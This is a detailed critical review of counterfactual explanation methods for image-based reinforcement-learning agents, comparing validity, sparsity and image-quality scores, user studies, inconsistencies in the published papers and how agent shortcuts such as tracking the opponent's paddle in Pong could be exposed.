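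Samadi and colleagues measure proximity as the average size of the change and sparsity as the percentage of pixels changed, so lower is better for both, unlike in the formulas above. For example, if ten of an image's 1,000 numbers change by 51 levels each, the formulas above give a proximity of 0.998 and a sparsity of 0.99. Samadi and colleagues' measures give 0.51 and 1% if the average is taken over the whole image.

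Huber and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.73 for their method on one Ms Pac-Man agent, meaning that 73% of the image stayed the same. Samadi and colleagues report 73.57% for the same method on another agent, but their figure is the share of the image that changed. The similar numbers are therefore not evidence that the result was replicated.

Other researchers also define sparsity inconsistently. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of medical AI, reports a definition of it as the share of features left unchanged, while *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses the share that changed.

 

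*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* mixes the two conventions in its bike-sharing tests, where higher proximity and lower sparsity are better. *CEL* (2026), a benchmark for counterfactual methods, lists differing metric definitions as one reason published results are hard to compare.

Validity also means different things for different methods. PDCF counts a counterfactual as valid when teacher and student switch to the same new action. CSE and GANterfactual-RL have no student, so their scores must follow another rule, presumably whether the agent picks the target action. The two rules should agree in most cases.

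The comparison of PDCF with the image generators also includes three measures of image quality:

- FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones, using the features that a trained image classifier extracts from them. Lower is better.
- LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) estimates how different an original and its counterfactual would look to a person. Lower means more alike.
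- The Inception Score is high when a classifier trained on photographs assigns each image confidently to one class and the whole set covers many classes.

### How often the counterfactuals work

The table gives the validity of each method for the nine agents. The scores for CSE and GANterfactual-RL are the same in both papers.

| Task and agent | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | PDCF | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
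| Highway, A2C | 88.38% | 78.05% | 97.38% | 98.97% |
| Highway, DQN | 99.82% | 73.88% | 87.38% | 100% |
| Highway, PPO | 80.59% | 75.19% | 97.38% | 99.97% |
| Roundabout, A2C | No result | 28.08% | 68.00% | 60.00% |
| Roundabout, DQN | No result | 81.65% | 60.63% | 100% |
| Roundabout, PPO | No result | 73.14% | 86.75% | 99.93% |
| Pong, A2C | 95.64% | 67.87% | 76.00% | 100% |
| Pong, DQN | 91.81% | 66.25% | 89.27% | 94.27% |
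| Pong, PPO | 71.28% | 85.04% | 91.77% | 99.61% |

PDCF has the highest validity of the three methods for five of the nine agents; the other two methods, GANterfactual-RL and CSE, are older. PDCF scores higher than GANterfactual-RL for eight agents, averaging 84% against 70%. CSE's training did not converge on the roundabout. For the other six agents, PDCF and CSE each score higher on three, and PDCF averages 90% against 88% for CSE.

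SAFE-RL has a higher validity than PDCF for eight agents, with an average of 95%. The exception is the A2C agent on the roundabout, for which all three methods with a result score fairly low. The agent may be part of the reason, because validity depends on the agent as well as the explanation method. If an agent almost never brakes, for instance, there may be no scene near the original in which it would.

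Some of the gaps in the table are small enough to be due to chance. Every validity figure for PDCF in driving, including those from the experiment with different values of $\lambda$, is a multiple of 0.125% before rounding, as would be expected from 800 tested counterfactuals per figure. With 800 independent tests, chance would move a score near 60% by up to about 3.4 percentage points in either direction, and a score near 97% by about one point. Retraining the agent or the student could move the scores further.

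Both PDCF and SAFE-RL can run every counterfactual on the agent before showing it to anyone, so a user need never receive an invalid one. With this check, a validity of 84% means that about one request in six gets no answer. This is a real drawback, but a milder one than giving users invalid counterfactuals 16% of the time.

### What pixel counts reward

PDCF changes less than 2% of the pixels, the best sparsity score on all nine agents. For the same agents, SAFE-RL changes between 45% and 61%, and the older methods change between 57% and 100%. The SAFE-RL paper doesn't include this comparison. It cites PDCF only in two general remarks, on the growing use of counterfactuals and on optimisation methods, and names CSE and GANterfactual-RL as the only available methods for agents that act on images.

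The gap is largely due to how the methods produce their images. PDCF's simulator draws the road in exactly the same colours as before, so only pixels near a moved car can differ. If a car covers 60 pixels of a 128 by 64 image, moving it clear of its old position changes 120 of the 8,192 pixels, or about 1.5%. A generator has to produce the road as well. Sparsity counts every changed pixel equally, however small the change, so if the generator makes the road's grey one level too light, every road pixel counts as changed even though the difference is invisible.

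The average size of the change helps to tell the two apart. SAFE-RL changes 57.90% of the pixels for the highway DQN agent, with an average change of 1.559. If that average is in grey levels and covers the whole image, a few new cars could account for nearly all of it, since cars that cover 1% of the image and differ from the road by 150 levels would contribute 1.5. Most of the other changed pixels would then have changed by too little to see. A fairer count would include only visible changes, such as those above ten grey levels. PDCF would probably still do best, but the gap would be much smaller than the current one of 2% of the image against half.

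Picture size also distorts the percentages. Moving the same 60-pixel car in a picture of 128 by 512 pixels would change under 0.2% of the picture. Any method that leaves an empty background alone will look sparse. As noted earlier, changing a few pixels can also change many features.

On proximity, PDCF has the best score for six agents and loses to GANterfactual-RL on all three roundabout agents. Those three results look wrong:

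| GANterfactual-RL | Pixels changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, A2C | 59.25% | 3.636 |
| Highway, DQN | 79.50% | 2.739 |
| Highway, PPO | 73.38% | 2.426 |
| Roundabout, A2C | 100% | 0.073 |
| Roundabout, DQN | 100% | 0.014 |
| Roundabout, PPO | 100% | 0.006 |

Taken at face value, the reported results mean that GANterfactual-RL changed every pixel of the roundabout images by about a hundredth of a grey level and made the DQN agent choose the target action 82% of the time. A change that small would be lost to rounding if the images were saved in an ordinary format. Yet Samadi and colleagues describe quite visible changes in these images, such as cars that fade out and a car that leaves the road.

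A difference in units would explain both oddities. If the roundabout images were measured on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255, the averages for the DQN and PPO agents would be 3.6 and 1.5 on the larger scale, close to those for the highway. Small fractions from the conversion could also make every pixel count as changed. This is a guess, but the alternative is that the images are adversarial examples. Either way, PDCF's worse proximity scores in three comparisons are weak evidence about the quality of its explanations.

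### What the image-quality scores reward

PDCF has the best FID for all nine agents, the best LPIPS for three and the best Inception Score for none. The paper nevertheless claims that PDCF is superior on all three measures.

PDCF's good FID is again mostly a result of its design. FID measures how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones as a group, and PDCF's pictures come from the same drawing program as the real ones. The score does show that PDCF avoids smears and half-erased balls. But FID is unlikely to detect two overlapping cars, which alter only a few dozen pixels, or a car on the roadside verge.

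LPIPS compares each counterfactual with its original, so it penalises any visible difference, including the one the user is supposed to notice. If the explanation is that a lorry would have had to be 15 metres closer, the picture should look different. SAFE-RL has a lower LPIPS than PDCF for all nine agents, between 0.008 and 0.072, but a higher FID for all nine. These results would be expected if PDCF makes clear changes in correctly drawn scenes while SAFE-RL makes fainter changes in slightly imperfect ones. SAFE-RL's low LPIPS and near-perfect validity could mean that it found small, well-placed changes or that invisible noise helped change the agents' actions, and LPIPS can't distinguish between these.

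PDCF didn't get the best Inception Score, but this doesn't count against it. The score relies on a classifier trained on photographs, which has no class for coloured boxes on a grey strip. Real highway frames also look much alike, so they should score poorly for variety, and a generator that distorts the cars in many different ways might score higher. Comparing the score with that of the real frames would be more informative, because the aim is to match them.

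FID also varies strangely between agents. CSE scores 0.088 on the highway for the A2C agent and 2.049 for the DQN agent, while SAFE-RL scores 0.064 on Space Invaders for the DQN agent and 7.129 for the PPO agent. The hundredfold difference on Space Invaders suggests that some training runs went badly. Samadi and colleagues concede that SAFE-RL improves image quality only marginally over the older methods.

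### The same methods, tested twice

CSE and GANterfactual-RL are the only methods in this group tested on the same games in two papers. Huber and colleagues ran both on Space Invaders and Ms Pac-Man, and Samadi and colleagues later did the same for the SAFE-RL paper. The table shows the range across agents, with all sparsity figures converted to the share changed.

| Game and method | Validity, first test | Validity, second test | Changed, first test | Changed, second test |
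|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, CSE | 17–18% | 71–100% | 6–11% | 53–71% |
| Space Invaders, GANterfactual-RL | 53–70% | 30–35% | 3–4% | 20–24% |
| Ms Pac-Man, CSE | 20–28% | 76–100% | 67–68% | 90–93% |
| Ms Pac-Man, GANterfactual-RL | 46–59% | 25–41% | 27–55% | 72–74% |

In the first test, GANterfactual-RL succeeds at least twice as often as CSE on every agent, but in the second, CSE succeeds at least twice as often as GANterfactual-RL.

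CSE's scores in the first test are close to chance. The Space Invaders agents have six actions and the Ms Pac-Man agents have five. If CSE's images were unrelated to the requested action, and the program requested every action equally often, the agent would choose the requested action 17% of the time in Space Invaders and 20% in Ms Pac-Man. CSE scored 17% and 18% in Space Invaders, and 20%, 20% and 28% in Ms Pac-Man.

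A faulty reimplementation seems an unlikely cause. Matthew Olson, the first author of both CSE papers, also co-wrote the GANterfactual-RL paper, which used the Space Invaders agents that he and his colleagues had trained for CSE.

The second test's result is more suspicious. Samadi and colleagues report that CSE overfitted in both games, producing "repeated scenes" that changed the agent's action in every test case, though their table gives 100% for only four of the six agents and 71% and 76% for the other two. A generator can achieve this by memorising one picture for each action. When a user asks why Ms Pac-Man went right instead of left, it returns its memorised picture of a scene where she goes left, regardless of the original scene. The agent does go left there, so the counterfactual is valid, but it doesn't explain why she originally went right.

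The way Samadi and colleagues tuned CSE may have encouraged this. They tried several sizes for its internal layers and kept the configuration with the best results. If they judged the results by validity, the choice would have favoured memorising.

The same thing may have happened to a lesser extent in driving and Pong. On the highway, CSE's validity rises with the size of its changes:

| Agent | Average change by CSE | Validity |
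|---|---|---|
| Highway, PPO | 2.331 | 80.59% |
| Highway, A2C | 2.413 | 88.38% |
| Highway, DQN | 12.99 | 99.82% |
| Pong, PPO | 3.978 | 71.28% |
| Pong, DQN | 4.369 | 91.81% |
| Pong, A2C | 5.560 | 95.64% |

The order is the same in Pong. Three agents per task are too few to establish a pattern, but PDCF has lower validity than another method in four comparisons, three of them with CSE, and those three are the cases at the bottom of each group. For the highway DQN agent, CSE's average change is more than five times as large as for the other two agents, which suggests that it replaced the scene instead of editing it. Counting only counterfactuals that are both valid and close to the original would prevent a method from improving its score by replacing the scene.

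GANterfactual-RL's lower scores in the second test have several possible causes. Samadi and colleagues trained new agents with Stable-baselines3. They also gave GANterfactual-RL the same settings as SAFE-RL, which they considered fair because the two generators have related designs, but settings that suit one may not suit the other. Huber and colleagues had removed four of Ms Pac-Man's nine actions, such as "Up & Right", because their effect depends on the situation. If Samadi and colleagues kept all nine, the generator had a harder task.

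SAFE-RL's validity was also much lower in Space Invaders (46% to 57%) and Ms Pac-Man (39% to 43%) than on the highway and in Pong (at least 94%). PDCF's scores on three visually simple tasks are therefore weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

### Inconsistencies in the published record

PDCF's scores changed a lot between versions of its paper. In the first version, from May 2023, validity on the highway was 70% for the A2C agent, 82% for DQN and 83% for PPO. By October, these scores had risen to 97%, 87% and 97%. On the roundabout, the scores fell from 73%, 76% and 93% to 68%, 61% and 87%.

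The first version gives no usable result for Pong because its Pong row copies the roundabout's validity scores and its returns, which are impossible in Pong. The claim that validity is above 83% for the PPO agent in all three environments relies on this copied row. That version also defines sparsity as a preset limit on the number of features the method may change, although the percentages in its table look like measurements.

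In the October version, "SAFE-RL" appears in place of "PDCF" in the main table's caption and in a sentence praising the method's sparse changes in Pong, presumably because the two papers grew out of shared drafts. The PDCF scores still seem to be PDCF's own, since one method changes under 2% of the pixels and the other changes about half.

The shared results for CSE and GANterfactual-RL are harder to explain. The PDCF paper reports running every experiment five times, on driving images of 128 by 64 pixels, while the SAFE-RL paper reports three runs, on images of 128 by 512 pixels for the highway and 448 by 448 for the roundabout. Averages over different numbers of runs on different images would not match to the last digit, so at least one of these descriptions must be wrong. The larger sizes are more likely to be right, since PDCF's printed parameter count also fits images of 448 by 448 pixels.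 But if PDCF ran on smaller images than the methods in the neighbouring rows, its scores aren't comparable with theirs.

Because of these errors, a difference of a few points between two methods deserves little weight until somebody else repeats the experiments. The errors don't show that the main results are false.

### What the example pictures can show

Plausibility is PDCF's main claimed advantage, but neither paper measures how many of the generated scenes are possible. The evidence for it consists of selected pictures. In one Pong example, the PPO agent picks "Down", and PDCF moves the ball further from the paddle to make the agent pick "NOOP". For the same scene, CSE draws a second ball without properly removing the first, and GANterfactual-RL draws an extra paddle and several balls.

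A program could check this on every image instead of a few. A legal Pong frame has one paddle on each side and at most one ball, so counting coloured shapes would be an easy test. In driving, the program could look for cars that overlap or are off the road. PDCF would pass the shape count by design, but its results on overlaps would be new information.

Samadi and colleagues also use the pictures to judge the agents. In the first version's roundabout example, PDCF moves a car closer to make the DQN agent pick "Slower", and they conclude that the agent is well trained. In a highway example, PDCF moves a car further away to switch the DQN agent from "Idle" to "Slower". That change makes little sense as a reason to slow down, so they conclude that its policy needs improvement.

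That may be right, but PDCF could also have caused the odd result, because it may have moved that car away unnecessarily. Without the check described earlier, which undoes the change to one car at a time, a picture is used only to judge the agent, whether sensible or odd, and cannot reveal a fault in PDCF.

### Replications and newer driving results

No independent group appears to have published a replication of the PDCF or SAFE-RL experiments, although Samadi and colleagues have released the code for both. The bike-sharing study ran GANterfactual-RL independently, but on lists of numbers, so it can't settle the disagreement about images.

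*RecourseBench* (2026) reruns published methods from a neighbouring field, which generate counterfactuals mostly for decisions about people, such as loans. It accepts a result within 15% of the original. One of the methods, CFRL, trains its generator with reinforcement learning. Its validity closely matched the published figure, but its sparsity and measures of realism did not, and only three of seven comparable scores passed. For another method, CEMSP, ten of fourteen passed. If a replication of PDCF went like CFRL's, validity would match the published results more closely than the finer comparisons of image quality would.

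Newer work on driving agents addresses different questions, so its results can't be added to the tables above. *D'BEAST* (2026) explains agents in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator with realistic 3D scenes. It keeps the road scene fixed and changes the agent's training. The method replays that training exactly, first in full and then with a recorded bad experience skipped or neutralised, and compares how strongly the resulting agents prefer one action to another. This can trace a preference back to a particular event in training, but it doesn't show which car in the present scene affected the agent's choice.

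*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) uses measurements closer to PDCF's. It reports validity and distance from the original for scenes with 15 to 19 obstacles. It limits each method to the same number of simulation runs, from 100 to 300, and includes a random search as one of the methods. In PDCF's driving comparisons, giving each method the same number of runs would show what PDCF gains from searching on its student instead of the agent, and a random search would provide the baseline that its validity scores lack.

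## Tests with known flaws and with human participants

A high validity score doesn't show whether a person who studies the counterfactuals learns what the agent relies on. Olson and colleagues tested this for their method, CSE, by building an agent with a known flaw and asking people to spot it. Huber and colleagues then set a harder task, asking people to tell apart agents with different goals. Samadi and colleagues ran no user study for either PDCF or SAFE-RL, so the evidence from human participants in these papers covers only the two older methods.

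### Do the images pass for the real game?

Olson and colleagues (2019) recruited 30 people who were not experts in machine learning. Participants played Space Invaders for five minutes, then rated 30 images in random order from 1 ("completely fake") to 6 ("completely real"). Ten images came from the real game, ten were CSE's counterfactuals, and ten came from a stripped-down version of CSE with only a generator, which drew images straight from the agent's internal numbers. The real images averaged 4.97, CSE's counterfactuals 4.00, and the stripped-down version's images 1.93, so most of CSE's realism comes from the parts that the stripped-down version lacked.

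The paper reports no statistically significant difference between the counterfactuals and the real images (p = 0.458). A p-value that high is hard to reconcile with a gap of almost a full point on a six-point scale. Even if it is correct, a nonsignificant result from 30 people doesn't show that there is no difference. CSE's images probably looked mostly real, but less real than the game's.

The same people watched a replay of the agent and rated how well they understood it, before and after seeing ten counterfactuals. Ratings rose for 15 people, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7 (p = 0.098). This is weak evidence, and people can misjudge their own understanding. Olson and colleagues conceded that an objective measure would be better, the obvious one being how well people predict the agent's next action. But they cite a study in which people given explanations sometimes predicted worse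 than chance, because agents can succeed in ways that people find unintuitive.

### An agent that can't see its own cannon

For their 2021 paper, Olson and colleagues deliberately gave an agent a flaw. People weren't supposed to be able to notice it just by watching the agent play, and most of their attempts failed. An agent that couldn't see half the screen played only in the other half. An agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Masking the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. An agent that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well.

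They finally masked the part of the screen that shows the agent's own cannon, a green ship at the bottom. The agent trained with this mask needed 160 million game steps, compared with 50 million frames for the normal one, but reached almost the same average score.

Sixty people took part, 30 in each of two groups. Each person played the game, watched one full episode by each agent, and answered two questions about which agent had a malfunction and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then worked through 20 scenes, ten per agent. Each scene came with a changed version in which the agent would supposedly act differently, with the differences highlighted in colour. For each scene, people ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their own ticks for each agent and answered the two questions again.

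One group saw CSE's counterfactuals, and the other saw real frames. To select each real frame, a program searched 25 million recorded frames for those in which the agent had chosen a different action and picked the one closest to the original, as measured inside the agent's network.

| Number of people who | CSE, before | CSE, after | Real frames, before | Real frames, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
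| Picked the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also named the flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

CSE raised the share of people who identified the flawed agent from 57% to 90%, and 60% could also name the flaw. With the real frames, the share fell from 63% to 47%, and only 17% named the flaw. Random guessing would get both answers right 12.5% of the time.

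The paper reports a p-value of $10^{-9}$ for the rise from 57% to 90%, but that value is far too small for a sample of 30 people. A standard test for paired answers gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021, depending on how many people switched from right to wrong, so the gain is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The paper also claims in one place that the real frames made people significantly better at finding the flawed agent (p = 0.0009), but its table shows that they got worse. That p-value matches a test for any change in the pattern of answers, and the pattern changed mainly because the number of people who couldn't tell rose from two to seven.

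### Why the flaw showed

The flawed agent's cannon did not move in any of CSE's counterfactuals, while the aliens, bullets and barriers did change. People could find the flaw by noticing which object stayed the same. The chart of their own ticks made this easier, and several participants credited it. When asked what helped, participants in the CSE group most often answered "mostly highlights", which they gave for 34% of the scenes. Because the study tested the counterfactuals together with highlights and a chart, it doesn't show how well the counterfactuals would have worked alone.

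The real frames failed because they differed too much from the original scene. Some had many more or fewer enemies, or came from a game that had just restarted. In one example for the flawed agent, the cannon moved, which hid the flaw. The frames were realistic and the agent had acted differently in them, but closeness to the original scene seems to have mattered more.

The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the two groups saw different target actions. Olson and colleagues chose a selection rule for each method to show it at its best. For CSE, the program picked the action that needed the largest change, since the smallest change often left the image untouched. For the real frames, it picked the action with the closest match.

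Most of CSE's counterfactuals may have been invalid. When Huber and colleagues ran CSE on these same two agents, its validity was close to chance. The images shown in the study may have been valid more often, since a program selected them differently, but Olson and colleagues report no validity for them. If most were invalid, people found a real flaw with the help of images that were wrong about what the agent would do.

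This is possible because CSE's generator learns which scenes accompany which actions. The masked agent can't react to its cannon's position, so changing the action probabilities does little to make the generator move the cannon. Huber and colleagues similarly argue that an object that never changes clearly shows that the agent ignores it, even if the generated images don't change the action. In their example pictures, neither CSE nor GANterfactual-RL moved the cannon for the flawed agent, but both sometimes moved it for the normal one. They conclude that their method, GANterfactual-RL, would reveal the flaw about as well as CSE, though they didn't test this with people.

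The study is therefore good evidence that people can use counterfactuals to find an object that an agent can't see, but it provides little evidence about whether they can learn how an agent responds to the objects it does see, such as how close a car has to be before the agent brakes.

### Three Pac-Man agents with different goals

Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play Ms Pac-Man with different rewards, so the agents had different goals.

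| Agent | Reward | Average game score | Average steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-ghost | Normal game points, highest for eating blue ghosts | 2,036 | 708 |
| Power-pill | Eating power pills | 1,488 | 696 |
| Fear-ghost | One point for each step without dying to a ghost | 944 | 6,490 |

The user study had 90 participants, recruited online, with 30 assigned to each of three groups. One group saw only scenes from the game and the action the agent chose in each. The other two also saw a counterfactual for each scene, generated by CSE for one group and by GANterfactual-RL for the other, with a slider that faded the original image into the changed one. After exclusions, 81 people remained: 30 without counterfactuals, 28 with CSE and 23 with GANterfactual-RL.

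In the first task, participants saw five scenes per agent, which a program had picked as important. From a list of six objects, including ghosts, blue ghosts and power pills, they chose up to two that they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy. For each of the three agents, they earned one point if they chose the object that the agent's reward favoured and no other object except Pac-Man.

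The average was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with CSE and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. Picking one object other than Pac-Man at random for each agent would average 0.60, so people who saw only the scenes did little better than guessing. GANterfactual-RL's lead over no counterfactuals is clear (p = 0.001), but its lead over CSE is less certain (p = 0.038).

It is uncertain whether CSE helped at all. Huber and colleagues had predicted that it would mislead people, so they tested only whether the CSE group scored lower than the group without counterfactuals, and found p = 0.953. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.09, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

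The exclusions may also have skewed the comparison. Huber and colleagues removed people who never looked at a counterfactual, who wrote nonsensical answers or who finished much faster than average. The first rule couldn't apply to the group without counterfactuals, which lost nobody, while the GANterfactual-RL group lost seven. The people who stayed in that group may have been more careful. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because if the seven had stayed and scored 0.80 each, the group's average would still have been 1.45.

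Huber and colleagues also compare their result with those of studies that tested other explanation methods on a similar task. People who saw saliency maps reached 37% of the maximum score, no improvement over showing the scenes alone. People who saw how the agent's expected reward split into its parts reached 60%, but that method requires an agent designed for it from the start. People who used GANterfactual-RL scored 1.65 out of 3, which is 55% (the paper reports 50%), and this method works on agents that are already trained.

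### Better understanding without better choices

In the second task, participants chose which agent in each pair they would want to play on their behalf, once to score more points and once to survive longer. Two of the agents survive for almost the same time, so Huber and colleagues dropped the survival question for that pair, which left five questions. Neither kind of counterfactual improved the answers. Going by the p-values, the GANterfactual-RL group may have done slightly worse than the others, but the difference could easily be chance.

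This may be because the fear-ghost agent survives by far the longest but scores the fewest points, as the table of agents shows. Huber and colleagues note that people often assume a longer life brings more points. A participant who understood all three agents perfectly but made this assumption would get both survival questions right and two of the three questions about points wrong. The counterfactuals show what an agent reacts to, but choosing the right agent also depends on knowing how the game rewards that behaviour.

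This limits the practical value of the first result, because people who approve or reject an agent are making the second kind of judgement. Samadi and colleagues also make it when they use PDCF's counterfactuals to call one driving agent more cautious than another. They are experts who know their simulator, so they may do better than online participants, but nobody measured this in the studies described here.

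The counterfactuals also did not make participants more satisfied. On a five-point scale, average satisfaction in the first task was 3.77 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with CSE, a significant drop (p = 0.004). The second task's averages were similar, at 3.75 and 3.14. GANterfactual-RL was no more satisfying than having no counterfactuals, and probably less, since a test of whether it increased satisfaction gave p = 0.996, which points strongly to a decrease.

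Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation helps. The group that understood the agents best was no more satisfied with its explanations. In the Space Invaders study, all 60 people said the explanations were useful, including the 30 in the group that became worse at finding the flawed agent. A developer who relied on user feedback would have kept the real frames and might have dropped GANterfactual-RL.

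Low satisfaction still matters, because people may stop using explanations they dislike. Some participants complained about visual faults in the images, and one wrote that the counterfactuals would have worked better with fewer faults. PDCF's simulator draws clean images, so people might like its counterfactuals more. But Huber and colleagues also suggest that counterfactuals take effort to interpret, which cleaner images wouldn't change.

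### Do sparser changes help people?

In the SAFE-RL paper, Samadi and colleagues say that a user study is outside its scope. They rely instead on earlier user studies, in which Olson and Huber and their colleagues showed that counterfactuals help people. They argue that SAFE-RL should help people too, because its counterfactuals are sparser than the earlier ones and therefore easier to compare with the original. They cite a paper on FASTER-CE, another counterfactual method, for the claim that sparsity makes comparison easier. The PDCF paper makes the same claim, but only as an intuition.

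Some of the evidence fits the idea that sparser changes make better explanations. GANterfactual-RL changed fewer pixels than CSE in the Pac-Man tests, and people learned more from it. But its images also produced the target action about twice as often, so sparsity may not be the reason. In Space Invaders, people did better with CSE's small changes than with real frames that differed in many places. That supports removing irrelevant changes, but it doesn't show that the relevant ones should be as small as possible.

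Olson and colleagues made some changes larger on purpose. For the flawed agent, they doubled CSE's usual entropy weight to make the differences easy to see. They also picked the target actions that needed the largest changes. The largest gain in any of these studies therefore came from counterfactuals that were deliberately not minimal.

Sparsity can also make a flaw harder to spot. People found the masked cannon because it stayed still across ten scenes while other objects changed. A method that changes one object per scene leaves nearly everything else still, whether or not the agent is flawed, so people would need many more scenes to notice that one object never moves. SAFE-RL also penalises changes to areas with low saliency, so an object might stay the same either because the agent ignores it or because the penalty discouraged changing it.

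Pixel counts may not capture what people notice, because they include changes too slight to see. A better test would be to show people counterfactuals from one method, vary the size of the change, and measure how often they find a planted flaw. PDCF would suit this well, because its weight $\lambda$ controls that size.

### Changing one object at a time

An experimenter can also find out what an agent relies on without human participants, by changing one object in the game and watching what the agent does. The experimenter picks this intervention to test a specific idea about the agent. PDCF's final test on the teacher is also an intervention, but the search picks the change.

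Olson and colleagues describe an influential use of this approach by Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Atrey and colleagues used counterfactual reasoning to check whether saliency maps explain an agent's behaviour. They found that the maps alone could lead people to wrong conclusions and that people shouldn't treat them as explanations. A map can mark an object as important without showing what the agent does with it, so viewers come up with a plausible explanation themselves.

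*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) examines DQN agents that easily beat the built-in opponent in Pong. When the experimenters hid the opponent's paddle, the agents could no longer return the ball. Maps of what mattered to the agents' decisions had marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agents were sensibly aiming the ball past their opponent.

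The likely reason is that the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down the screen, so the height of its paddle indicates the height of the ball. During training, an agent can track the paddle instead of the ball without playing any worse. The paper compares this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level during training. When experimenters moved the coin, agents ignored it and ran to the end.

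Hiding the paddle isn't conclusive by itself. The agent had never encountered a screen with one paddle, and a neural network may fail on an unfamiliar image for reasons unrelated to the missing object. Hiding an irrelevant object of the same size would be a useful control.

An earlier experiment avoids this problem. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained in a purpose-built version of Pong against an opponent that always follows the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training, the agents often won with the full 21 points. Against an opponent that follows the ball only while the ball is moving towards it, they did no better than if they had moved at random, and they did equally badly against people.

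In this test, the opponent's paddle stayed on the screen and only its movements changed. It stopped following the ball while the ball was travelling towards the agent, which is when the agent needs to know where the ball is. The paper suggests that the agents had used the paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. They may also have learned shots that beat only one style of play, but that would explain such poor results less easily.

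Neither experiment shows that the agents ignored the ball altogether. An experimenter could test that by moving the ball and leaving the opponent's paddle in place, which is the kind of change PDCF can make.

### How a student could expose the Pong shortcut

PDCF's student for Pong receives the positions of both paddles and the ball, so it has the information needed to copy the shortcut. Whether its counterfactuals would reveal the shortcut depends on what the student learns from those positions.

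Let $o$ be the height of the opponent's paddle, $b$ the height of the ball and $p$ the height of the agent's own paddle. Suppose that the teacher has learned the shortcut in its purest form. It moves up when $o > p$ and down when $o < p$, whatever the ball does. Suppose also that the student computes the score

$$w\,o + (1 - w)\,b - p,$$

and moves up when it is positive. A perfect copy has $w = 1$. If the student learned to match the teacher's score $o - p$, its average squared error would be

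$$(1-w)^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[(o-b)^2\right].$$

If the opponent followed the ball perfectly, $o$ and $b$ would always be equal and the error would be zero for every $w$, so the student couldn't learn which object the teacher uses from any amount of recorded play. In practice the opponent's paddle lags a little, and the student can learn the right answer only from the small gaps between $o$ and $b$. If the average squared gap is 4, the error is 4 for a student that uses only the ball, 1 for one that weights both equally and 0 for a perfect copy.

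In a scene with $p = 50$ and $o = b = 60$, the teacher moves up. We search for the smallest change that makes the student move down, keeping the agent's own paddle fixed for simplicity.

| What the student uses | Change found by the search | Teacher's action afterwards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's paddle ($w = 1$) | Paddle down by just over 10 | Down | Passes and reveals the shortcut |
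| Ball ($w = 0$) | Ball down by just over 10 | Up | Fails |
| Both equally ($w = 0.5$) | Both down by just over 10 | Down | Passes but hides the shortcut |

If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the explanation is that the agent would have moved down if its opponent's paddle had been lower. Anyone who knows Pong would find that suspicious. If the student uses only the ball, the candidate fails the test on the teacher. Repeated failures of this kind are a clue that the teacher doesn't respond to the ball as it should.

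The student that uses both the ball and the opponent's paddle is troublesome because its counterfactual passes the test and looks sensible, with the ball lower and the agent moving down to meet it. Undoing one change at a time would show which one affects the teacher's action. The teacher still moves down if the program puts the ball back, but moves up again if the program puts the opponent's paddle back instead.

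Samadi and colleagues don't report how often PDCF moved each object in Pong. In the PPO example described earlier, PDCF moved the ball. If the opponent's paddle didn't move, the agent responded to the ball itself, at least in that scene. Counting such cases across all the counterfactuals that passed would show whether any of the three Pong agents depends on the shortcut.

Image generators are less suited to finding this flaw. They learn from recorded games in which the ball and the opponent's paddle sit at similar heights, and their training penalises images that look unlike those games, so they will tend to move the two objects together. Any criterion that counts a scene as plausible only if it resembles normal play has the same problem, because the two objects are rarely apart in normal play.

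### How missing features would hide it

Suppose instead that somebody leaves the opponent's paddle off the student's list, thinking that an agent only needs the ball and its own paddle to return a shot. The student can't copy the shortcut, but it can imitate the teacher well by using the ball. The student and teacher disagree only when the agent's paddle is between the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. If these heights differ by 3 pixels on a field 150 pixels high, and the agent's paddle is equally likely to be anywhere, they disagree 2% of the time. They would disagree more often in real play, since the agent's paddle tends to be near the ball.

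A student could therefore have a high fidelity and a good return and still be wrong about what the teacher uses.

The student's counterfactuals always move the ball. The list doesn't include the opponent's paddle, so the result depends on where the program draws it. If the program leaves the paddle at its old height, the teacher's action doesn't change and the candidate fails. An engineer who sees many failures might blame poor distillation and train the student for longer, which wouldn't help.

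If the program instead runs the simulator forward to make the motion look natural, the built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball. The teacher reacts to the paddle, the candidate passes, and the resulting explanation is that the agent would have moved down if the ball had been lower. The more realistic redrawing makes the explanation more misleading, because the validity score is high and the shortcut stays hidden.

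The same could happen on the road. Suppose the student's list covers only the nearest cars, while the images also show a queue further ahead. If the teacher slows down for the queue, the cars in between usually slow down too, and the student learns to link braking to them. Its counterfactuals would then describe an agent that reacts to the car in front, although the teacher is reacting to the queue, which isn't on the list.

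Adding features to the student helps only with the ones that somebody thinks of. A more direct check is to intervene on every item the simulator draws, whether or not it is on the student's feature list. The program could remove or move each item in turn, keep the rest of the scene fixed and record how often the teacher changes its action. Any unlisted item that often changes the action belongs on the list. The Space Invaders agent with the masked cannon is a convenient test of this check, because the count for the cannon should be zero.
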